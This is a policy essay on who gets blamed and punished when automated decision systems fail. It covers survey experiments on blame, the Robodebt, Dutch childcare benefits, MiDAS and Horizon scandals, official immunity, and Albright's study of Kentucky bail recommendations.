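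Two sets of experiments compare how much people blame software with how much they blame humans. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used real bail cases from Broward County, Florida. About 200 people read cases in which a judge had followed the advice of either an AI program or another judge, and a similar number read cases in which the program or a judge decided alone. In the advice cases, respondents blamed an AI adviser about as much as a human one, and did not blame either very much. They did not rate the judge who took the advice, so the results can't show whether following advice reduced the blame on that judge.

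Both groups agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the decision. They wanted this more than blame or compensation, and they expected a program that decided alone to give reasons, just as they expected a judge to. But they more readily saw humans than programs as having the task of protecting defendants or preventing crime, and the authority and skill to do it. The respondents were younger and more liberal than Americans overall, so the exact ranking may not hold for the whole public.

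*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three later experiments in which 1,153 people were asked about an AI system that made decisions without a human. In one story, it rejected a woman for a job at a software firm. In others, it classified an emergency patient at a hospital as not critical, and in some versions the patient died in the waiting room. Respondents rated the system, its developer, and the firm or hospital separately, so they could blame all three as much as they liked.

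Participants blamed both the developer and the hospital heavily, but for different things. Blame rose most for the developer when the system gave a discriminatory reason, such as the patient being a woman, and most for the hospital when the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame whoever had control over what went wrong. A developer decides how the system reasons, while a hospital decides where to use it and can limit the damage. On this view, people would mostly blame a benefits agency if a bad program left families without money, and its vendor if the program had used ethnicity.

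Blame for the system hardly changed, even when the system gave a plainly discriminatory reason. It depended mainly on whether respondents thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought so blamed the system about as much as they blamed the humans, and they blamed its developer slightly more than other respondents did. So there was no sign that the machine drew blame away from its developer.

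In 2022, Lima and other co-authors raised the worry that a program which explains itself will seem more like a responsible agent. In the same experiments, a simple, non-discriminatory explanation did not change how much people blamed the system, the developer or the organisation. The explanations were only a sentence long, so a chatbot that discusses a claimant's case with her might still seem more like a responsible agent. But an agency should not expect to escape blame by adding a line of reasons to its letters.

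### How overseers see their own part

Officials also judge themselves, and someone who doesn't feel responsible for a decision may not check it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten flights, a problem such as bad weather arose, and the overseer had seven seconds to choose an action. Of six possible actions, a support system blocked any it rated as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. Overseers could also reject all the available actions, but they seldom did.

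Overseers left with one option by the support system felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had understood less and done less to cause the result. Yet they made the best decisions in this task, because the system never removed the right action when there was one. Leaving overseers two options instead of six made no detectable difference to how responsible they felt or how accurate they were.

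Every option in the last flight led to a crash, but overseers with two or more options felt more responsible than those with one when they filled in the questionnaire straight afterwards. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. A benefits program might give officials an "approve" button and a "refer" button that nobody has time to use. The officials might then feel that the decisions were theirs, although they could change almost none of them.

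The overseers held the developer about equally responsible however many options they themselves had. Their view of the AI system is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change while its results report a difference between people with one option and people with six. The participants were also beginners with nothing at stake, whereas a caseworker who has to face an angry family may feel responsible however few options there are.

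Faas and colleagues did not ask observers how they judged an overseer with only one option, but the lending experiments suggest that observers might be less forgiving than the overseer. When the partner was an AI system, respondents assigned 64 percent of the responsibility for discrimination to an employee in the story, but 56 percent to themselves in the same position. The gap was similar when the partner was human, so the AI system did not create it. The public may still disagree with an official who thinks "I only approved what the program gave me."

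### Why the results differ

Some experiments that appear to conflict measured different things. A slider that divides 100 points between two parties measures the human's share of the blame, while separate scales measure how much blame each party gets. Suppose people would give an official who decides alone 7 points of blame out of 10. They would give the official and a human colleague 6 points each if the two decided together, but would give the official 6 and an AI system 3 if the system took part instead. The official's share is then 50 percent with the colleague and 67 percent with the AI system, so a researcher using a slider would report that AI increases human responsibility. A researcher who compared the official's blame with and without the AI system would report that the blame fell from 7 to 6. The results from the bank and from MIT could therefore both be true of the same official.

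This doesn't explain why the MIT study and the drunk-driving experiments got different answers, since both compared a decision-maker who had an algorithm with one who had no advice. The difference between suspected prejudice and poor judgment is a better explanation, but it remains a guess until somebody tests both kinds of wrongdoing in a single experiment.

Blame also depends on who has the final say. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used stories in which a human and an AI system both contributed to a bank hack. In one, the AI system told the human to make money, and the human decided to do it by hacking banks. When each side had some freedom, people put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. A judge who signs a release order is in the hacker's position, even if a program suggested the release. If a benefits program stops payments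 by default and an official reviews only complaints, the program has carried out the decision, and people might blame the agency or the vendor instead of the official.

In the drunk-driving story, the judge explicitly had the final say, whereas the cause of the mistake was unclear in the lending stories, so people seem to have relied on their assumptions about humans and machines. Better records could therefore change who gets the blame. If an agency can show that the program supplied the false figure and that the official had 72 seconds to notice it, observers no longer have to guess whether the official or the program was free to act. But records showing that the official ignored a clear warning will count against the official.

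Even the name of the technology may affect whom people blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared car warning systems and found that people divided responsibility between the driver and the system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both kinds of system as mere tools. Whether a reporter calls New Jersey's risk score a checklist or an AI system could change how much people blame it, even though the score works the same way and the judge has the same control.

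### From a rating to a penalty

People can blame a judge in a survey without having to act on that opinion. Leib and colleagues' respondents considered people slightly more responsible for following an AI adviser than a human one, by about 2 points in 100, but did not pay to punish them more, even though the penalty was less than a pound. The voting result in the drunk-driving experiment similarly suggests that small differences in blame don't lose a judge votes. However, those respondents were also answering a survey, not voting after a campaign in which an opponent had publicised the pedestrian's death.

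Vignettes also supply facts that the public often lacks. Respondents learn what the algorithm recommended, what the official did and that the decision turned out badly. In the Rodgers case, the risk scores are not public. Blame in a real case also depends partly on who talks to reporters first and which records the agency releases. Vignettes leave out these influences because every respondent reads the same account.

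Formal sanctions depend on rules that survey respondents don't apply when they rate blame. A judge with the highest possible blame rating is still immune from damages, while a caseworker with a much lower rating might lose their job. A survey also averages hundreds of opinions, whereas only a few people decide on a sanction. A prosecutor can bring a charge based on their own judgment, and a manager can dismiss a caseworker whom most of the public would forgive.

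## Who was punished when automated public systems failed?

In four failures of government software, public bodies wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing or stealing money. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare benefits from people who often owed nothing. The Dutch tax administration scored childcare benefit claims for risk and pursued parents over trivial errors. In Michigan, a program called MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud. The British Post Office billed the people running its branches for shortfalls that appeared in its accounting software, Horizon, and prosecuted many of them. Inquiries and courts have examined these cases closely enough to compare the people who controlled the systems with the people harmed by the systems' mistakes.

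### How the systems produced false accusations

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records might show only a total for the year. According to the overview by the royal commission into the scheme, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services divided such totals evenly across the period they covered and compared the result with what the person had declared.

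Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her employer's record shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having hidden A$500 in each fortnight of unemployment. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the supposed overpayment is

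13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600.

A 10 percent penalty brings the debt to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer exactly what it had paid them. The new scheme targeted 866,857 discrepancies from only three financial years, and its savings depended on officers not reviewing most of them. Recipients had to disprove the figure online, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. People who had moved and never saw a letter could get a debt by default.

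In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) states that the government raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

A similar error occurred in MiDAS, which Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to make fraud findings without human review from October 2013 to August 2015. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that the program spread a worker's quarterly earnings across every week and inferred fraud if the worker had reported no income for one of those weeks. It also sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated those who didn't reply as guilty. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment.

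The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the program had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Even the lower rate is far too high for accusations of fraud. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much staff helped, because they may have seen different kinds of cases.

The Dutch model ranked claims for checking but did not decide them. According to *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022), it learned from past data and used several dozen indicators, including income, citizenship and the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Officials reviewed the claims with high scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model gave them no reason for the score. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small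 as a missing signature.

In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software built by a company that Fujitsu later took over. Faults in the software could make a branch's accounts show a false shortfall. Self-employed subpostmasters ran the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for losses. To keep trading, they had to declare their accounts at the end of each period, even if they could not find the cause of a shortfall. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015.

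Matthias's argument about a responsibility gap depends on machines that change their own rules. Only the Dutch model learned from data, and people had still written the repayment rules that turned a small error into a ruinous debt. Robodebt's averaging was arithmetic that an official could check by hand. People could have foreseen these failures, so unpredictability would not explain a lack of punishment.

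### Who could have stopped them?

Several people could have stopped Robodebt before it began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. A document sent to two ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, one of the two ministers and a future prime minister, signed it on February 20. By March 3, the draft Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was necessary and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

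The royal commission found that Morrison knew the plan still involved averaging and should have asked why the legal problem had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) found that one reason the warning failed was that Mark Withnell, an official who helped prepare the proposal, had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services.

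The royal commission said that by early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was cruel and probably illegal, and the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it. The scheme continued for almost three more years. A tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions repeatedly rejected averaging, but few people appealed. Terry Carney, a legal scholar who had ruled against the method as a tribunal member, writes in *Part II* of a collection edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) that tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of robodebts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, investigated the scheme in 2017. According to the anti-corruption commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation.

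Frontline staff had information about the scheme but no authority over it. In anonymous submissions reported by Johnson (2023), staff told the royal commission that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The Canberra Times reported that other public servants told the commission their warnings had not been taken seriously. Staff gave these accounts after the scheme collapsed, when they had reason to distance themselves from it. But the Australian Public Service Commission also concluded in 2024 that junior officers had properly raised concerns and that their superiors had not listened.

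In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the Dutch tax administration, gave a similar warning. She advised that the administration had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice. In December 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensating victims.

The Post Office's managers were better placed than its branches to discover Horizon's faults, because they could compare complaints from across the country and question Fujitsu. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reported the inquiry's finding that they should have known about the faults but still insisted in prosecutions that the data was accurate. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, also thought that some less senior employees knew or should have known that Horizon could make mistakes, according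 to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Responsibility therefore extends below the executives, but an employee who suspected a bug had much less power than they did to end the prosecutions.

### Who was blamed, and what happened to them?

In all four cases, blame fell first on the people the system had accused. Blame shifted towards senior officials or organisations only when courts, journalists or inquiries established that the accusations were false.

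| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Calculated debts from averaged income | Selected claims for checks | Made automatic fraud findings | Showed false shortfalls in branch accounts |
| Who could have stopped it | Ministers, department heads and senior lawyers | Ministers and tax officials; parliament and courts could have softened the rules | Agency managers | Post Office executives, with help from Fujitsu |
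| Whom officials blamed first | Benefit recipients | Parents | Unemployed claimants | Subpostmasters |
| Who took public blame later | Ministers and senior officials | The cabinet and the tax administration | The agency and the state government | Post Office executives and Fujitsu |
| Consequences for those in charge | Conduct findings against 12 people; corruption findings against two | Ministers resigned; no criminal investigation | The agency's director moved to another post | Public disgrace; the former chief executive lost an honour |
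| Who paid compensation | Australian government | Dutch state | State of Michigan | Mainly the British government |
| Latest position | Investigations finished; payments due to continue until 2028 | Compensation programme has outlasted the cabinet that began it | State settled for $20 million | In July 2026, the rest of the inquiry's report was still unpublished |

Robodebt produced the most detailed findings against named officials. The Public Service Commission investigated 16 people and found that 12 had broken the service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. It named only two, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell had committed 12 breaches, including failing to make sure the department got legal advice in 2017. She had also caused averaging to resume that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the resulting debts might be wrong. Renée Leon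 had committed 13 breaches, including misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019.

Neither former department head could receive a penalty, because both had left the service. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* explains that the government had to change the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission could investigate former department heads. For five years, former staff found in breach must disclose the finding if asked when seeking public service work. Of the 12 people in breach, only four were still public servants. Their recommended penalties included reprimands, fines and demotions. One of the four retired before receiving any, so at most three of the 12 could have received a workplace penalty.

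The anti-corruption investigation looked at six people, including Morrison and Campbell, and found corrupt conduct only by Withnell and Wilson. This is consistent with the findings against Campbell, because a department head can break a conduct code by failing to check whether a scheme is lawful, while the corruption findings concerned intentional deception. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the investigators blamed departmental failings for Morrison not realising that he had received misleading advice. The royal commission had been harsher on him because it thought his job as minister required him to ask about the missing legal warning, but failing to do that job is not necessarily corrupt.

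The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions they made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal court. In Bovens's terms, the investigation secured answerability, by giving the public an account of what happened, but not punishment. That outcome is inadequate for anyone who thinks deceiving Cabinet or an ombudsman deserves more than a published finding.

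Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek acknowledged the findings in their joint *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* and said that the other investigations were complete. Some officials faced workplace penalties, and public findings can badly damage a career, so the Greens' complaint that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free" (The Point, 2026) isn't quite right. It is closer to the truth about ministers, none of whom resigned over the scheme. The Australian Government said in its response to the royal commission that ministers in the previous government bore ultimate responsibility. That government belonged to a rival party, which gave the new one a political reason to say so, but the royal commission's findings support much of the criticism.

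In the Netherlands, the junior finance minister Menno Snel resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which criticised the government, parliament and the administrative courts. In January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, and on January 15 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned. The resignation had little effect on Rutte's position. An election was already due in March, and he stayed on as caretaker. His party won the most seats and he led the next government.

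Michigan moved the agency's director to another post in early 2017, after the scale of the false fraud findings became public. The move was mild compared with what claimants had suffered, since some had lost wages or tax refunds to penalties for fraud they had not committed.

The contrast was greatest in the Horizon case, because subpostmasters went to prison. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the effects on victims "disastrous". Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. That year Paula Vennells, who had run the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, lost her CBE, a national honour, which was a public disgrace but a far lighter punishment than prison.

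The Horizon record is incomplete. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) shows that the rest of the inquiry's final report was still unpublished on July 8. Before the report can criticize people, they must receive a warning letter and a chance to respond. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* says that participants learned in November 2025 that these letters would not go out until January. The police are also investigating. It is too early to conclude that the executives have escaped punishment, but they have already had years without punishment that the convicted subpostmasters did not.

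The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, said in *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. This fairly describes a problem of many hands, but investigators need to know who made which choice before they can decide whether anyone deserves punishment.

### Who paid?

Governments paid nearly all the compensation. Australia paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, and documents from the royal commission later gave victims grounds to seek more. Under the settlement Beach approved in June 2026, the Commonwealth will pay up to another A$548.5 million. This includes A$475 million for compensation, from which a litigation funder takes A$35 million, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme's total cost to the government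 exceeds A$2.4 billion and that about 125,000 people have registered for compensation.

Many of them will receive modest amounts. People who repaid money can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, while those who did not can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Others can ask for an individual assessment, which requires evidence but may pay much more. Beach expects the last of these payments by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

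The victims had accused five senior officials of misfeasance in public office. Roughly, this means that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers, and either knew that this was likely to cause harm or recklessly disregarded the risk. The Commonwealth paid a settlement, which ended the case without a finding on whether the five had committed misfeasance. If a court had found against them, Beach thought it would have had little difficulty holding the Commonwealth liable too, because they were its employees carrying out its programme.

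This arrangement makes sense for victims. No official could compensate hundreds of thousands of people, and a person who has lost A$5,000 needs the money more than a judgment against an official who can't pay. But a large payment is therefore weak evidence that anyone in government suffered for the mistake.

The Dutch state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. In 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data, although a fine on a public body only moves money from one part of the state to another. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million in 2022, months after its supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their rights under the state constitution.

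In Britain, the government had paid more than £1 billion in Horizon compensation by the summer of 2025. But delays and disputes continued, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025) made 19 recommendations for improving the process. An executive at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, told members of parliament in January 2024 that the company had a moral duty to contribute. Until it does, taxpayers will bear costs for which Fujitsu admits some responsibility.

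### Why officials seldom pay damages

American officials have legal protection that makes it hard to collect damages from them personally. Judges have the strongest protection and are immune from damages for judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they completely lacked jurisdiction. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. The girl had no lawyer or hearing, and believed that doctors were removing her appendix. The Supreme Court still held that the judge was immune.

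Courts justify this immunity partly on the grounds that someone loses almost every contested hearing, and if each loser could sue, judges might choose the decision least likely to lead to a lawsuit. A defendant can still appeal, but a successful appeal brings no damages, so immunity leaves some victims of serious mistakes uncompensated.

Absolute judicial immunity depends on the task a judge is performing. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a judge did not have this immunity for firing a probation officer, because that was an administrative decision. A bail judge who orders detention based on a bad risk score is protected. A judge's decision to buy the software for the court might be considered administrative, though other rules could still protect the judge.

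Prosecutors are also immune when they present a case in court. Many other officials, including police officers and benefits managers, have qualified immunity. They are liable for damages only if they violated a clearly established constitutional or federal right that a reasonable official would have known about. This defence could seem easy to raise when the technology is new, since there may be no earlier case about similar software.

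Michigan officials argued in *Cahoo* that qualified immunity protected them. In 2019, the federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claim against them, because it was clear long before MiDAS existed that the state had to give people notice and a chance to respond before taking their property. The ruling did not establish that the officials were liable, but it shows that automating a decision doesn't make an established right unclear. An official would have a better defence if the complaint concerned a technical flaw whose legal importance no court had considered.

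### What can still happen to a judge?

Judges who are immune from damages can still be prosecuted for crimes, professionally disciplined, publicly criticized and, in some states, voted out of office. In 2016, Judge Aaron Persky of Santa Clara County, California, sentenced Brock Turner, a Stanford student convicted of sexual assault, to six months in jail. The prosecutor had asked for six years in prison. A campaign to remove Persky followed, and in June 2018 about 62 percent of voters chose to recall him.

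California's judicial disciplinary body had found no misconduct by Persky, noting that the sentence was lawful and consistent with the county probation department's recommendation. The case shows that following a recommendation may not protect a judge from the public, although it didn't involve an algorithm. Similarly, judges in Ozer and colleagues' experiment got no less blame when they followed a probation officer's advice. One case can't show how often this happens, and Persky was the first California judge to be recalled in more than 80 years.

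The threat also varies by court. New Jersey judges do not face elections. The governor and the state senate decide after seven years whether to reappoint them, and those reappointed can serve until age 70. The judge in the Rodgers case therefore risked press criticism and possibly difficulty with reappointment, but not a recall campaign. Federal judges are safer still, since Congress can remove them only by impeachment.

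### Does this record support the crumple zone thesis?

Horizon fits Elish's idea best. The subpostmasters were the people nearest the software. They signed accounts they could not properly check, and took the blame for the software's errors while executives defended its reputation. Like the safety driver in the Uber crash, they also suffered criminal punishment, but many of them had done nothing wrong and were accused of thefts that never happened.

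The three benefits cases fit the thesis less well. There is little sign that the public blamed junior officials, and most of the known consequences fell on much more senior people. The Australian conduct investigations concerned managers and senior executives, while commissioners praised frontline staff for raising concerns. In the Netherlands, ministers resigned, and in Michigan, the head of the agency changed jobs. If the thesis predicts that a benefits agency will let its caseworkers take the blame in a scandal, these cases count against it.

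Robodebt and the automatic part of MiDAS are a weak test, however, because they had largely removed the official who might have taken the blame. The Dutch system is a better test because officials still reviewed the claims that the model selected, with little information about why it had selected them. Those officials resemble nominal overseers, but none of them became the public face of the scandal, which brought down a cabinet. Horizon may have differed because each subpostmaster was personally liable for a particular set of accounts, while the Dutch reviewers worked anonymously for an agency with one obvious political head.

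Citizens took the blame first in the benefits cases, and may even have filled the role that Elish gives to the operator. Robodebt transferred work from compliance officers to recipients, who had to find old payslips, enter their earnings online and correct a calculation that they often did not understand. This made recipients responsible for checking the software without giving them the information or authority to do so. Some confirmed their annual income because the figure was right, but were not warned that the department would average it and use it against them.

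This extends Elish's idea of a crumple zone, which normally forms after an accident, when people have to explain a visible harm. In these cases, the software's mistake was itself an accusation, so victims looked guilty before anyone knew the system had failed. False debts could persist for years because a claimant's denial sounded like what a dishonest claimant would say. Blaming the accused therefore kept people from investigating the system and finding the error.

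Politicians can reinforce this suspicion. Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the royal commission later heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny. The commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for the Department of Human Services from 2016, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism of Robodebt. Tudge's conduct is better evidence of deliberate blame-shifting than anything in Elish's aviation cases, but it was a response to critics and doesn't show that anyone designed Robodebt to make recipients look guilty.

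The record supports a more limited version of the thesis, that people with little control over automated systems can suffer badly for the systems' mistakes, especially while the organisation controls the evidence. These people are not always officials, and blame may shift to more senior people when an inquiry can compare thousands of cases. By then, though, the punishment may already have happened, and a finding against an executive in 2026 can't restore the years a subpostmaster lost after a conviction in 2006.

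### The failures that never reached an inquiry

These four cases are not a representative sample of failures. They became scandals because many people suffered, some of them organised, and lawyers or journalists obtained documents the agencies had not volunteered. An inquiry with that much evidence is well placed to identify the managers responsible. A single wrong bail decision or cancelled benefit may lead only to an interview between a caseworker and a supervisor. Studying famous scandals could therefore lead us to overestimate how much of the blame senior people usually get.

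Disciplinary secrecy makes it hard to find out who was punished. The Australian Public Service Commission says that several hundred conduct investigations take place each year, and the law normally prevents it from naming the people involved. There are good reasons for this, since publicity could keep a junior employee from getting a later job over a minor breach, and might make people less willing to cooperate. But outsiders can't tell how many of those cases involved software, or whether a caseworker was reprimanded for approving a mistake that a manager had made almost impossible to catch.

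The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Agencies may quietly correct many software errors without punishing anyone, because the official reported the problem early or a supervisor saw that the workload was unreasonable. Counting these cases would make the crumple zone look rarer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and for managers to respond. If agencies follow that advice, some failures should end before anyone is blamed, and they will leave even less trace in the public record.

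## Does fear of blame make officials decide better?

Few officials are punished for a decision they made with software, but the possibility could still affect how all of them work. Being careful is one way to avoid blame, though often not the easiest. A judge who might lose an election over a bad release has a reason to read the file closely. The judge also has a reason to jail the defendant without doing so, because a person in jail can't commit a crime that ends up on the evening news.

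### Accountability in the laboratory

In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether accountability makes people more careful with automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied two mistakes that automation bias can cause: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which people follow the system despite contradictory evidence. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported better results among people who saw themselves as accountable. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

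Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on simulated flights in highly computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking. If the feeling does matter, that weakens the argument from punishment, because an agency can threaten officials much more easily than it can make them feel responsible. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, points out that much of the research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, not with automation.

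Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed that wider research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. It works best when people learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that

- has views they don't know;
- wants an accurate decision;
- cares more about how they decided than about the result;
- knows the subject reasonably well;
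- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what the people they answer to think tend to adopt that view, which saves them from forming their own. Once they have committed to a position, people tend to look for arguments to defend it.

The third condition reflects a difference between process accountability, which concerns how someone decided, and outcome accountability, which concerns how the decision turned out. Suppose a judge releases ten defendants who each have a 10 percent chance of committing a crime. On average, one of them will, even if the judge assessed all ten perfectly. A forum that looks only at outcomes will blame the judge for that case, but one that looks at the process will ask what the judge read and why release seemed reasonable. In the research Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, process accountability generally led people to weigh evidence more evenly, while outcome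 accountability made them more likely to stick with a failing course of action.

The public anger that follows a murder by a released defendant meets few of these conditions. Voters know little about the defendant's file, they ask about it only because of the outcome, and the judge can guess beforehand which mistake will upset them. The psychological research therefore gives little reason to expect that fear of such anger will make judges think more carefully.

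### How a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

A recommendation could affect judges who fear blame by giving them reputational cover, which is some protection from blame if the recommended choice turns out badly. Researchers have trouble detecting this effect because courts usually introduce a recommendation together with a new prediction, and judges might be responding to either. Albright found an exception in Kentucky, where judges had the predictions before they had the recommendations.

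In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer telephones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to be released. From March 2011, officers scored each defendant with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. Officers could tell the judge whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the number itself.

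A state law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation covered about 90 percent of cases, while judges had been granting lenient bail in only about a third.

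Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The recommendation was based on risk levels that judges already had, so it should have changed nothing if recommendations mattered only for the information they contain.

Albright also looked closely at the boundary between moderate and high risk, where defendants with nearly the same score got different treatment. After the law took effect, having 13 points instead of 14 raised a defendant's chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation was not the only difference between these defendants. Those with 14 points also had the "high risk" label, and more of them had a previous felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves

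12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points,

an increase of about 40 percent on the 16 percent of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

The law required the officer and judge to discuss the risk level, which they could previously leave out of their conversation. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were hearing risk levels for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The "low" label raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio of the two suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

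This gives a lower limit for the effect of the recommendation. If the whole of the old 6.5-point gap came from labels that judges used in 80 percent of cases, the full effect of the label would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. The law would have added this effect in the remaining 20 percent of cases, so the recommendation accounts for at least

6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 = 4.6 percentage points.

The recommendation increased lenient bail in these marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. That range accounts for the missing conversations but not for statistical noise, which is considerable because less than three months of the data come from before the law.

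Albright also ruled out some other explanations. The same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That could have changed who was in jail, so she excluded those offences. She also looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points on the checklist. Judges hardly need a checklist to see that these people are low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

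### Was it fear of blame?

Albright explains the result with a model in which judges care only about their reputations. A judge who grants lenient bail looks mistaken if the defendant then misses court or commits a crime. A judge who sets strict bail doesn't, because the defendant's misconduct seems to justify the strictness. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. The judge still pays some price for jailing people, and sets strict bail when

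chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of a visible mistake > expected cost to the judge of strict bail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, a visible mistake would do the judge 10 units of harm, and setting strict bail would do the judge 1.5. Lenient bail then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, so the judge sets strict bail. Now suppose a recommendation to be lenient lets the judge share the blame, which cuts the harm from a mistake to 6. The expected harm of lenient bail falls to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the judge chooses it, even though the defendant is just as dangerous as before. The recommendation raises the risk below which the judge is lenient from 15 percent (1.5 ÷ 10) to 25 percent (1.5 ÷ 6).

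McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature". Albright also offers anecdotes. In New York, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

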